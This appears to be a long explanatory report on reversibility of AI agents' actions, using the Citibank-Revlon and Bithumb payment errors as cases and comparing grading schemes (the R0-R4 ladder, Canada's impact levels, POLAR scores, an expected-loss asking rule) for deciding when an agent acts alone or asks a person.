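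A bank that agrees to cancel an accepted order can charge the sender for its resulting losses and expenses, including reasonable lawyers' fees, unless the parties' agreement or the payment system's rules provide otherwise. The sender owes these even if the cancellation fails, so the $100 handling cost could grow considerably without improving the chance of success.

### Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders

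Two large human errors, neither involving an AI agent, show how much reversibility depends on whether the recipients have to agree.

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon on behalf of the lenders. On 11 August it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million of its own money, which paid off all the remaining principal three years early. The three people who approved the transaction all believed that setting one field in the software would keep the principal inside the bank, but the manual required setting three fields, according to the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

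An employee noticed the mistaken payment at about 9:00 the next morning, and Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million.

Refusing to return the money was very profitable. Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. At 25 cents, a lender who returned $1 million would have held a loan worth about $250,000, so keeping the money left the lender about $750,000 better off.

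The lenders' decisions were also far from independent. One of the ten managers, Brigade, acted for 42 lenders with about two fifths of the money in dispute. They held about $211 million of the loan, according to the trial court's findings in Justia's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

Citibank began suing on 17 August 2020, and the trial court quickly froze the disputed money. New York law generally requires people to return mistaken payments, but a creditor may keep a payment that settles a debt owed to it if it made no misrepresentation to obtain the money and had no notice of the mistake.

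On 16 February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the exception applied. The payments matched the lenders' debts to the penny, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect Citibank of an error on this scale. He found no sign that the lenders had relied on the money to their detriment before Citibank told them of the mistake, but he held that binding precedent didn't require creditors to show such reliance.

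The judge later unfroze the money while Citibank appealed. The bank objected that it might have trouble recovering the money even if it won, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi’s Mistaken Loan Payment*. A legal right to repayment is little use if the recipient no longer has the money when a court recognises that right.

On 8 September 2022, the Second Circuit reversed the outcome, holding that the exception didn't protect the managers because they had notice of the mistake and the lenders had no right to repayment at that time. The court noted that an employee of one manager had asked internally whether the payment could be a mistake, but that none of the ten had asked Citibank or Revlon.

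In December 2022, Citibank reached an agreement with all ten holdouts. Lawyers for both sides told the court that about three quarters of the mistaken payments had come back by then (Insurance Journal, 2022). The case ended after the last holdouts agreed to return their share of the disputed $504 million, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*.

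Citibank noticed its mistake within a day, but getting everyone's agreement took another 28 months. At an illustrative return of 2% a year on $500 million, the delay cost the bank about $23 million before legal fees. A company that needed the money within a month should have treated *q* as close to zero for the ten managers, even though they eventually agreed.

### Bithumb's mistaken bitcoin credits

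On 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb was giving out prizes totalling 620,000 won (about $420). An employee selected bitcoin instead of won as the unit, and the system credited customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth over $40 billion. The Turkish news report *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti* says that Bithumb noticed after 20 minutes. Within 35 minutes of the error, it had blocked trading and withdrawals for the 695 affected users, according to RTHK (2026).

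The credits were entries in Bithumb's own records, and no bitcoins had moved on the blockchain, the public ledger of bitcoin transfers. Bithumb couldn't have sent that many anyway. At the last quarterly count, it held 175 bitcoins of its own and 42,619 for customers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*.

Bithumb recovered 618,212 of the bitcoins, or 99.7%, before customers could sell or transfer them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026). It could presumably do this by correcting its ledger, without anyone's agreement. But the Turkish report attributes the recovery to both account corrections and voluntary returns and doesn't give the share from each, so 99.7% is best read as an upper limit on what Bithumb reversed by itself.

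Customers had sold or transferred the other 1,788 bitcoins. Bithumb had recovered 93% of these by the next day, which left about 126, worth roughly 13 billion won ($8.9 million). Bithumb may have taken some of the 93% from sale proceeds still in customers' accounts. If so, it needed customers' cooperation for between 126 and 1,788 bitcoins, or 0.02% to 0.3% of the total.

This small remainder has taken much longer to recover. A Bithumb representative told Financial News (2026) that staff were contacting customers "one by one" to persuade them to return what they had sold. By 10 March, about seven bitcoins were still outstanding. Most recipients had cooperated, but some insisted they had no duty to return anything, according to The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026).

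Lawyers told Korea JoongAng Daily that Bithumb would probably win civil claims for repayment. It had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won, so nobody could plausibly claim to have won thousands of bitcoins. Criminal charges looked less certain, because in 2021 South Korea's Supreme Court had acquitted a man who received bitcoins by mistake and moved them to another of his accounts.

In March, Bithumb sued four customers for a total of about 714 million won. It won its first case on 27 August, when a court ordered a customer to repay 194 million won. 홍 (2026), in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*, reported a third win on 28 October; the largest claim, about 500 million won, was still undecided.

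The mistake also harmed people who had no part in the reversal. As recipients sold their credits, the price of bitcoin on the exchange briefly fell about 17% below the price elsewhere. Bithumb paid users about 2.5 billion won in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*), about three and a half times the amount it was suing for.

| | Citibank | Bithumb |
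|---|---|---|
| Mistaken payment | $894 million | 620,000 bitcoins, as ledger entries |
| Time until somebody noticed | About 15 hours | About 20 minutes |
| Share the payer could reverse alone | None | Up to 99.7% |
| Time to settle the last claim | 28 months | Over nearly nine months, with one suit undecided |

Noticing the mistake quickly helped Bithumb because the credits were still on a ledger it controlled. Citibank had already sent the money out, so it would have had to ask the lenders for repayment even if it had noticed within an hour. A company could similarly have its agents issue refunds as store credit first, and release the cash a day later. Until then, it could reverse a mistaken refund without asking the customer.

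### What an outside service can offer in advance

An agent may not even know whether there is anything to reverse. If it sends a request to an outside service and the connection times out, the request may have failed, it may have succeeded, or the service may still be working on it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, study how an agent should continue in this situation. The $10,000 transfer shows what can go wrong (the times are invented):

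1. At 10:00 the agent asks a payment service to send the money.
2. At 10:01 the connection times out without an answer.
3. At 10:02 the agent checks the list of payments and finds nothing.
4. At 10:03 it concludes that the request failed and sends it again.
5. At 10:05 the service completes both requests, and the supplier receives $20,000.

A reversal can fail in the same way. If the principal had changed their mind and the agent had tried to cancel at 10:03, it might have found no payment to cancel, reported no problem, and missed the payment that appeared two minutes later.

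The agent lacks information that only the service can provide, so better reasoning alone can't solve this. Zhu and colleagues list the capabilities that matter, and the principal can check for most of them before letting the agent use the service.

| What the service offers | How it works | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate detection | Each request carries a key, and the service ignores repeats while the key is valid | The request at 10:03 does nothing |
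| Status reports | The agent can ask what happened, and knows how out of date the answer may be | The agent knows how far to trust the empty list at 10:02 |
| A time limit on completion | The service guarantees that an accepted request will take effect within a set time, or not at all | With a limit of ten minutes, the agent waits until 10:10 and checks again |
| Final confirmation | A reply shows that the outcome is settled, and not only that the request arrived | A reply of "received" doesn't count as proof of payment |
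| Cancellation or compensation | The service provides a reverse action and states its conditions | The agent can cancel the payment once it knows that the payment exists |

These capabilities work best together. A status report showing no payment gives little assurance while an earlier request could still go through. Duplicate detection stops working once the key expires. If the service offers no way to cancel an accepted request, software on the agent's side cannot guarantee cancellation. Duplicates have some legal protection, since paying twice is one of the mistakes that section 4A-211 recognises.

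The principal's own permission can lapse in the meantime. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the sender may withdraw approval, or the recipient's contact details may change, while a message is waiting in a queue.

Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes, making 58 comparisons. The models completed 9 of the 58 tasks in a way that the evidence could confirm when they had only the evidence from the services, and 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step. The same safety check screened every action in both conditions.

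The planner received a list of all the ways each service might behave, a considerable advantage that a real agent would rarely have. Even with the list, 28 of the 58 tasks ended without a confirmed completion. An agent that cannot confirm completion should report that the outcome is unknown, because both "done" and "undone" would be guesses.

### A bond posted before the action

Another approach is to settle in advance who will pay if a reversal falls short. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system called Recourse. Before the agent acts, the company that runs it posts a bond, which is money set aside for possible claims. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, holds the bond and pays it out under fixed rules, so a customer harmed by the agent doesn't need the company's goodwill to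 collect.

Suppose an agent may delete old rows from part of a customer's database, and a recent copy is available if it deletes too many. Recourse admits an action only if it meets six conditions:

- Its effects stay within a declared scope, such as that part of the database.
- A recovery method is ready to use, with a recent enough copy and permission to restore it.
- The contract names the evidence that will show what happened, and how trustworthy its source must be.
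- The covered loss is recoverable and measurable, such as missing rows and hours of downtime.
- The payment rule gives an amount for every valid result of the recovery.
- The bond covers the largest possible payment on top of any claims that are still open.

If something goes wrong, the recovery runs first, and the bond covers only the remaining loss, up to a limit. In the database example, the limit is $1,000 per claim and the bond is $10,000. When the evidence is clear, the contract pays unless someone challenges the claim within a set period. If the evidence is missing or disputed, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

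Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a simulated database with deliberate faults. They compared Recourse with a system that checks permissions and attempts recovery but pays no compensation. Across ten sets of runs, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 12.6 percentage points. This is a relative reduction, so it means that about half of the uncompensated harm remained. One of their detailed comparisons shows where the reduction came from, in artificial units of harm:

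| System | Harm before recovery | Recovered | Paid from the bond or escrow | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks and recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Ordinary escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

In this comparison, stricter admission reduced uncompensated harm slightly more than compensation did. Of the 2,530-unit reduction, the bond paid for 1,198 units. The other 1,332 units of harm never happened because the systems with money set aside allowed fewer of the actions to run.

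Ordinary escrow, in which a platform holds the money, gave the same result because it used the same payment rule and limits. However, a platform could refuse to pay or block a challenge, while the blockchain version's smart contract follows its rules even if the platform objects. The test didn't measure how often platforms refuse, so it gives no reason to prefer the blockchain version when the customer already trusts the platform.

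Recourse also needs other people's cooperation, though at a different point, because someone has to watch for inflated claims and challenge them. In one simulation, uncompensated loss rose to about five times its usual level when nobody did this. Automatic payment requires evidence that the service itself has signed or that anyone can check. In the trials with local copies of real services, only the operator's own software signed the evidence, so under the system's rules those claims would have gone to arbitration.

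Recourse's largest limitation is that it doesn't cover stolen or leaked data, public disclosure, irreversible transfers, damage to reputation, physical effects, or unlimited knock-on losses. The paper recommends strict approval before actions that carry these risks. The $10,000 payment to the wrong supplier would probably fall outside the system, as would a payment like Citibank's. A bond can guarantee compensation from the company that runs the agent, but it can't force the recipient to return the money.

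## Combining cost, time, harm and consent into action tiers

Even when a company knows what an action costs to reverse, how long that takes, what harm the action does in the meantime and who has to agree, it must still decide whether its agent may act alone. Deciding this for every tool call would be slow, so companies can group actions into tiers. An action tier is a group of actions with the same rule on autonomy, such as act alone, act and notify, ask first, or never act alone.

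A company can assign actions to tiers using an ordered list of described classes, a score between 0 and 1, or an expected financial loss. The three methods often place the same action in different tiers.

### The R0 to R4 ladder

Waghmare and Sufi pair each of their five classes with a suggested rule on autonomy. Most of the examples here are illustrative.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested rule | Example |
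|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent, within the declared boundary | Act alone | Searching for flights |
| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private expense report that has a version history |
| R2, compensable | A known step can produce a result that the principal accepts as equivalent, and its cost has a known limit | Ask first, unless a budget approved in advance covers it | Booking a flight with an €80 cancellation fee |
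| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time | Closing an employee's account |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Emailing a client |

A person can still authorise an action marked "never act alone", so R3 and R4 have similar rules in practice. By default, the software that Waghmare and Sufi released prompts for approval of everything from R2 upwards. It makes no decision for R0 and R1, so the client's existing permissions apply.

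An action with several effects gets the highest class among them. If an agent moves a meeting in a private calendar (R1) and also posts the new time on a public website (R4), the whole action is R4. A call that the software doesn't recognise is also R4.

An action's class can depend on how the agent uses a tool. For example, a file editor changes the file when it saves an edit but not when it only previews one. A rule that lowers a class has to describe a specific safe form of the call, because a call with no obviously dangerous words can still be dangerous. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

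The class can also depend on the agent's earlier actions. Once an agent has read data, an optional guard raises the class to R4 for any call that could send information out, unless every destination is on an approved list. For example, an agent that has just read a client's file could leak the file's contents through something as ordinary as a web address.

If the software has no record of a tool but trusts the server's hints, it uses them to assign a class. It classes read-only tools as R0 and other tools that deal with outside entities as R4. Of the rest, it classes destructive tools as R3 and non-destructive ones as R1. No combination of hints produces R2, so a client can't use them to identify a refundable booking.

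The ladder grades reversibility, not severity, so a €400 flight and a €50,000 venue are both R2 if the principal can cancel them on known terms. Waghmare and Sufi don't offer the ladder as a substitute for limits on severity or permission.

### Canada's four impact levels

Governments face a similar problem when they automate decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated systems into four levels and describes each level's typical effects by both reversibility and duration. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025. The descriptions and rules here are from before that amendment.

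| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Who makes the decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
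| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

GCcollab's November 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive*, proposed changing "reversible" to "easily reversible" at Level I. The scale would then also account for how much effort a reversal takes.

Effects that are harder to reverse usually last longer, but not always. When the benefits office wrongly suspended a family's housing payment, a clerk could reverse the decision in ten minutes, but the mistake had lasted a month. No level describes an effect that is easy to reverse but long-lasting. Conversely, an hour of severe pain is brief, but nobody can undo it.

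In practice, a questionnaire determines the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the points is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

Reversibility and duration belong to a group of impact questions worth at most 52 points. A system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would total 31%, or Level II, even if its decisions were irreversible. Any real system would score points elsewhere, but adding up points allows low scores on other questions to offset an irreversible effect. The R0 to R4 ladder doesn't allow this, because the highest-rated effect determines the overall rating.

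The two schemes also treat missing information in opposite ways. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing can lower the system's level. On the ladder, an unknown call goes straight to R4.

The tool also deducts 15% from a department's risk score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points. A system with 92 points (54%, Level III) would drop to about 78 points (46%, Level II). Some safeguards, such as a process for challenging decisions, make mistakes easier to reverse, while others, such as consulting experts, may prevent mistakes but don't help reverse them.

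### POLAR's reversibility score

*POLAR* gives each action a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). A human curator first uses five relations to record how each tool's effects can be undone. In the formulas, *w* is the curator's confidence in the record and ℓ is a loss weight, both from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Meaning | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the change | *w* | Locking an account, which another tool can unlock |
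| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own change while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the number of bags on a reservation |
| Compensation | Another step undoes the change but leaves a loss | *w* × (1 − ℓ) | Changing a flight and paying the difference in price |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 | Redeeming a single-use certificate |
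| External side effect | Something leaves the system | 0 | Sending a certificate by email |

Before a call runs, *POLAR* checks the current state of the bookings or accounts and looks for a way to undo each proposed step, starting with the last. The undo plan gets the score of its weakest step. Under the main policy, the system refuses the call if it finds no complete plan or if the score is below 0.80. One alternative policy asks the user to confirm, and another only keeps a log.

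Suppose a curator has a confidence of 0.95 that cancelling the €400 flight works as recorded. If the loss weight is the fee's share of the fare, the €80 fee gives a weight of 0.20, and the score is

0.95 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.76.

This score is below 0.80, so the system refuses the booking. With a €60 fee, the loss weight is 0.15 and the score is 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81, so the booking goes ahead. The system refuses the booking if the fee is above about €63.

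Under the weakest-step rule, a plan scores 0 if any step scores 0, so several reversible steps can't hide an irreversible one. But the rule ignores how losses add up. Ten bookings that score 0.81 each would score 0.81 together, although reversing them all would mean paying ten fees. The system adds up losses only when choosing between undo plans that have already passed.

### An expected loss in money

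An expected loss can include all the quantities defined so far. The following formula is an original synthesis of them and not a published or tested scheme. If an action turns out to be a mistake, the expected loss is

L = *q*(C + H + R) + (1 − *q*)(A + M),

where *q* is the probability that every outside party agrees in time, C is the cost of the reversal, H is the harm done before it is complete, and R is the loss that remains afterwards. If the reversal fails, the principal has spent A on the attempt and suffers M, the whole loss from a mistake that nobody reverses. M already includes the harm over time, so H doesn't appear in the second bracket.

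The ticket terms require the airline to accept a cancellation of the €400 flight, so *q* is 1. Reversal costs €95 and there is no further harm, so L = €95. For the $10,000 transfer, which has a 60% chance of repayment, the formula gives $4,100, as before.

Time enters through H and *q* rather than through a separate term. A slow reversal increases H, and an outside party's agreement after the deadline counts as a refusal, which lowers *q*. If a reversal has a deadline but needs nobody's agreement, as with the deleted domain name, *q* can instead be the chance that the principal acts in time.

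### When the agent should ask a person

Whether the agent should ask depends on both the expected loss and the cost of people's time. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is a mistake, *d* the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches, and *k* the cost of asking, including any delay.

If the agent acts alone, the average loss per action is *p*L. If it asks first, the principal pays *k* every time, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − *d* of the mistakes. The average cost is then *k* + *p*(1 − *d*)L. Asking is cheaper when

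*p* × *d* × L > *k*.

In words, the agent should ask when the loss that a reviewer would prevent on average is larger than the cost of asking.

Suppose 2% of the agent's actions are mistakes, a reviewer catches 80% of them, and asking costs 3 units of currency, treating a euro and a dollar as one unit each. Asking about the flight saves an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × 95 = 1.52, which is less than 3, so the agent books it without asking. Asking about the transfer saves an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × 4,100 = 65.60, so the agent waits for approval. Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds 3 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 187.50.

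Changing one input at a time shows how firm each answer is.

| Input | Starting value | The agent asks about the flight if the input | The agent stops asking about the transfer if the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 2% | Rises above 3.95% | Falls below 0.09% |
| Share of mistakes caught | 80% | Can't change the answer, since 100% gives only 1.90 | Falls below 3.7% |
| Cost of asking | 3 | Falls below 1.52 | Rises above 65.60 |
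| Expected loss | 95 or 4,100 | Rises above 187.50 | Falls below 187.50 |

The flight could easily change tier, since an agent that makes twice as many mistakes should ask about it. The transfer's tier is much more secure and would change only if fewer than about one transfer in 1,100 were a mistake, or if the reviewer caught almost nothing. Under the same rule, with the same 60% chance of repayment and $100 handling cost, the agent can make transfers of up to about $219 without asking.

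The rule assumes that reviewers never block a correct action. If a reviewer blocks 1% of correct bookings and each blocked booking costs the principal €100 in higher fares, asking costs almost €1 more on average.

Asking too often takes up reviewers' time and may also lead them to catch fewer mistakes. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people supervised automated systems less well when they only had to monitor them, and relied too heavily on systems that were usually right. If requests about cheap bookings made a reviewer careless enough to catch 30% of mistakes instead of 80%, the value of reviewing the transfer would fall from 65.60 to 24.60.

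### Acting and then notifying

For some mistakes, telling the owner after the action is better than asking before it. Suppose an agent may switch off the shop's booking page for maintenance, and a wrongful shutdown costs €50 an hour. Switching the page back on costs almost nothing. With a message, the owner would notice after one hour instead of eight, which reduces H from €400 to €50. Reading a message costs €0.50, and the other figures are as before.

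| Policy | Calculation | Average cost per shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Act without a message | 0.02 × €400 | €8.00 |
| Ask first | €3 + 0.02 × 0.2 × €400 | €4.60 |
| Act and notify | €0.50 + 0.02 × €50 | €1.50 |

Notifying the owner is cheapest here because most of the harm comes after the first hour and the owner can stop it. Notifying would be much less useful for the false security warning, which does half its harm in the first hour. It also works only if somebody reads the message, so a company shouldn't rely on it for actions at night.

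### Five actions under the three methods

The methods disagree about all five actions below. The scores use *POLAR*'s formula, with a confidence of 0.95 for every reversal and a loss weight equal to the reversal fee's share of the price. These inputs are invented because *POLAR*'s published version covers only airline, retail and telecom tasks. The last column multiplies the expected loss by 0.016 (the 2% chance of a mistake times the 80% catch rate) and compares the result with 3, the cost of asking.

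| Action | Ladder | Score | Asking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the €400 flight | R2: ask or use a budget | 0.76: refuse | 0.016 × 95 = 1.52: act alone |
| Book the €50,000 venue | R2: ask or use a budget | 0.90: act alone | 0.016 × 2,500 = 40: ask |
| Switch off the booking page for maintenance, without a message | R3: ask | 0.95: act alone | 0.016 × 400 = 6.40: ask |
| Email an itinerary to a client | R4: never act alone | 0: refuse | 0.016 × 20 = 0.32: act alone |
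| Pay a supplier $10,000 | R3: ask | 0: refuse | 0.016 × 4,100 = 65.60: ask |

The score and the asking rule give opposite results for the flight and the venue because the score depends on the share lost and the asking rule on the amount. Cancelling the venue loses a smaller share but far more money, so a principal who wants to limit the damage from a single mistake should prefer the asking rule. Both bookings fall in R2 on the ladder because their cancellation terms are known, and the amounts are handled through the budget.

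The shutdown can be undone exactly, so its score is high. The score leaves out harm done before the reversal, which is the only significant loss in this case. The ladder requires the agent to ask first because the action affects availability, and it would require this even if the page were down for only a minute. Under the asking rule, the agent may act alone if somebody would notice a mistake within about 3 hours and 45 minutes.

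Both the ladder and the score give the email the strictest grade because nobody can make the client unread it. Under the asking rule, the agent can send it without asking, assuming that a wrong meeting time costs about €20 in corrections and annoyance. If the email contained another client's confidential prices and the loss were €50,000, the rule would give 800 and the agent would have to ask. The answer therefore depends on whether the system can tell a harmless email from a damaging one before sending it. If it can't, the ladder's flat rule is safer.

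No method lets the agent make the $10,000 payment alone. The ladder and the asking rule send it to a person, while the main policy of *POLAR* refuses it even if the principal wants to pay and the details are correct. A company that needs to pay its suppliers would have to use the policy that asks for confirmation. The R3 grade is debatable, because the payment belongs in R4 if the grader assumes that the supplier will refuse to return the money.

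### Objections to each method

R3 combines actions with little in common. Suppose an agent wrongly disables an employee's account and also pays the wrong supplier. Both actions are R3, although an administrator can restore the account in a minute, while recovering the money depends on a supplier who has a reason to refuse. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class groups all changes to access and availability with recoveries that need a human.

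The ladder is defensible as a way to decide when the agent should ask, since it should ask in both cases. But the ladder doesn't help the person who has to answer, or a company trying to make its agent's mistakes less expensive. A faster help desk would fix the account problem, while the payment needs a check on the recipient before the money leaves. The company should therefore record C and *q* separately, even if it uses the ladder for permissions.

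A score has a different weakness. Its two decimal places can make a curator's guesses look like measurements. In the flight example, changing the loss weight from 0.20 to 0.15 reverses the decision, and two sensible curators could easily differ by that much. Multiplying the factors also hides which one is low. A reversal that is certain to work but loses 24% of the value scores 1 × 0.76 = 0.76, and so does a free reversal that the curator is only 76% confident will work. The first needs a cheaper cancellation policy, and the second needs a test of whether the reversal works.

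*POLAR* addresses this by keeping the guesses open to inspection. It reports the step that caused each refusal, and it doesn't count relations drafted by a language model until a curator accepts them. This is better than asking a model for a verdict with no explanation. But a reader can check a loss weight only by asking where it came from, and *POLAR* warns that relations written by hand may still be wrong. A company would avoid much of this problem by showing the confidence and the loss weight next to the score.

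Calculating the expected loss takes even more inputs, and few companies know how often their agent is wrong or how likely a supplier is to return money. But a company only needs to know which side of the threshold an action is on. For the transfer, any error rate above 0.09% gives the same answer, so an estimate of 0.5% to 10% is precise enough. For the flight, the answer changes within that range, so the agent should ask before acting at first while the company counts how many of its proposals were wrong.

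Averages create a more serious problem when a rare mistake would be ruinous. Suppose a clean-up command has a one-in-two-million chance of wiping a company's only customer database, a €5 million loss that would bankrupt it. The rule gives

0.0000005 × 0.8 × €5,000,000 = €2,

which is less than €3, so the agent would run the command alone. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, and if it were really one in a million, the result would be €4 and the agent would ask. Even with the right probability, an average is little comfort to a company that can go bankrupt only once.

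The best reply is to apply a limit before calculating the expected loss. If M is more than the principal could survive, or the action could harm someone's health, safety or rights, a person must approve the action whatever the formula gives. The company can then use the expected loss for actions below the limit, and treat unrecognised calls as R4. This keeps the ladder's caution where the estimates are weakest, and lets the agent book a cheap flight without asking.

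### How an action can earn a lower tier

A company can often change the action itself so that the agent needs less supervision.

In **prior-state capture**, the system saves what the agent is about to change. Overwriting the only copy of a file is R4, but with a saved copy it can become R1. Waghmare and Sufi require the company to declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. The system has to confirm the copy before the action runs, and if saving fails, the original class applies. The log must also identify the copy each decision relied on. A copy of a private file justifies a lower class only for changes to that file. It doesn't cover a payment, a disclosure or any automation that the change sets off.

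If losing the file would cost €2,000, the asking rule gives 0.016 × €2,000 = €32 and the agent has to ask. If restoring a copy costs €5, the rule gives €0.08 and the agent can act alone.

**Delayed sending.** The system holds a message or payment for a set time so that somebody can stop it. If a wrong email to a client would cost €1,000, the rule gives €16 and the agent has to ask. If the system holds each email for ten minutes while another program checks it and stops 90% of mistakes, the expected loss from a wrong email falls to €100 and the rule gives €1.60. On the ladder, the queued message is restorable, but releasing it is still R4 because no override can lower the class of a disclosure.

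**Disabling instead of deleting.** An agent that tidies up old accounts could disable them first and delete them 30 days later. If an account holds files worth €8,000, a wrongful deletion gives €128 under the asking rule. Re-enabling a disabled account might cost €50, including the owner's lost time, which gives €0.80. On the ladder, the change only moves the action from R4 (deletion without a copy) to R3, and the agent has to ask at both levels. The later deletion needs its own check, since by then it may be the irreversible step.

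With a **pre-approved budget**, the principal approves a total in advance instead of each action. Suppose the agent may have up to €300 in possible reversal costs outstanding. Three flights that cost €400 each, with a reversal cost of €95 each, use €285, so the agent has to ask before booking a fourth. A limit on reversal costs is more informative here than a limit on prices, because the flights cost €1,200 but reversing all three would cost only €285. But once a flight's cancellation deadline passes, the whole fare is at risk, so that flight has to count as €400 against the budget.

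A budget limits the total loss from repeated small mistakes, which none of the three methods does when grading each action separately. It doesn't make any single booking easier to reverse, and nobody checks the bookings one by one.

### What the approver should see

An approver can judge little from a permission request that names only the tool. The approver for the $10,000 transfer could instead see the following (the details are invented).

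| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Pay $10,000 to Northfield Supplies for invoice 208 |
| Evidence that it is correct | The invoice amount matches, but the account number is new |
| How to reverse it, and who must agree | Cancel with the bank before it accepts the order; afterwards, the bank or the supplier may have to agree |
| Deadline | The bank accepts orders from 17:00 |
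| Worst case and average | A loss of $10,100, or $4,100 on average if the payment is a mistake |
| Safer alternative | Hold the payment until someone has phoned the supplier |

The new account number is probably the most useful item because the approver can check it. The worst case should appear next to the average, since a mistaken payment will never cost exactly $4,100.

Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, an interface with some of these features. It classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. If the user asks for a rollback, the interface previews which completed steps it would restore or replay, and marks effects it cannot automatically compensate for. This information helps most before approval, when the user can still choose another action.

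TaskVM also shows the values the user wants, the facts that must stay the same, and what the applications currently display. If an agent postpones a briefing by a day, it should change the calendar entry and the team announcement but not the flight booking. An approver who sees only the planned clicks could easily miss a change to the flight.

In a study with 37 participants, TaskVM increased people's sense of control over recovery and their trust in the agent, compared with a chat interface. The researchers replayed the agent's actions with the same results in both conditions, so the study measured how people felt about the agent, not whether they approved the right actions. More trust could do harm if it makes approvers less careful, so a company should insert known mistakes into some requests and measure how many its approvers catch. This would give it a value for *d*, which the asking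 rule needs.

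## What tests of graded schemes have found

Nobody has published a test of the asking rule, but researchers have tested the R0 to R4 ladder and *POLAR*'s score, mostly on recorded or simulated tasks. Tests on such tasks can show how a scheme grades actions and where it would stop an agent, but not how much harm it prevents.

### Agreement between graders

A grading scheme is of little use if two people give the same tool different grades. Waghmare and Sufi drafted grades for a registry of 536 tools, then took a sample of 150 for Sufi to grade again. Sufi left two payment tools ungraded because there was too little evidence about how they work. Of the other 148 grades, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

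| Registry class | Tools graded | Sufi agreed | Sufi graded higher | Sufi graded lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The grades agreed for 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the ladder, but for only 17 of the 80 in the middle. R1 matters most in practice, because it is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a class that requires approval.

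The sample contains a far larger share of R1, R2 and R3 tools than the full registry, so the 51% match rate makes the registry look worse than it is. If each class's match rate held across all 536 tools, about 74% of the grades would match. For about 18% of the tools, Sufi's grades and the registry's would still differ on whether the agent has to ask.

Much of the disagreement arose because graders made different assumptions about details missing from the tools' descriptions. Suppose a tool renames a task in a company's project tracker, which keeps old versions. The change is R1 if the principal can restore the old name and only colleagues have seen the new one. A grader who assumes that only an administrator can restore it would choose R3. Another might assume that the tracker emails the new name to a client, count this as disclosure, and choose R4. Each grade could be right for some company's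 tracker. Graders also differed on whether to consider possible failures.

Sufi, a coauthor of the scheme, approved 139 of the 148 grades in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the review doesn't measure independent agreement. Some of the proposals were wrong. For example, the system put a browser search tool in R0 because it missed an option to write the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi had planned an experiment with three graders, but no second or third set of grades exists. They therefore report no agreement statistic and don't treat the 51% as a measure of accuracy.

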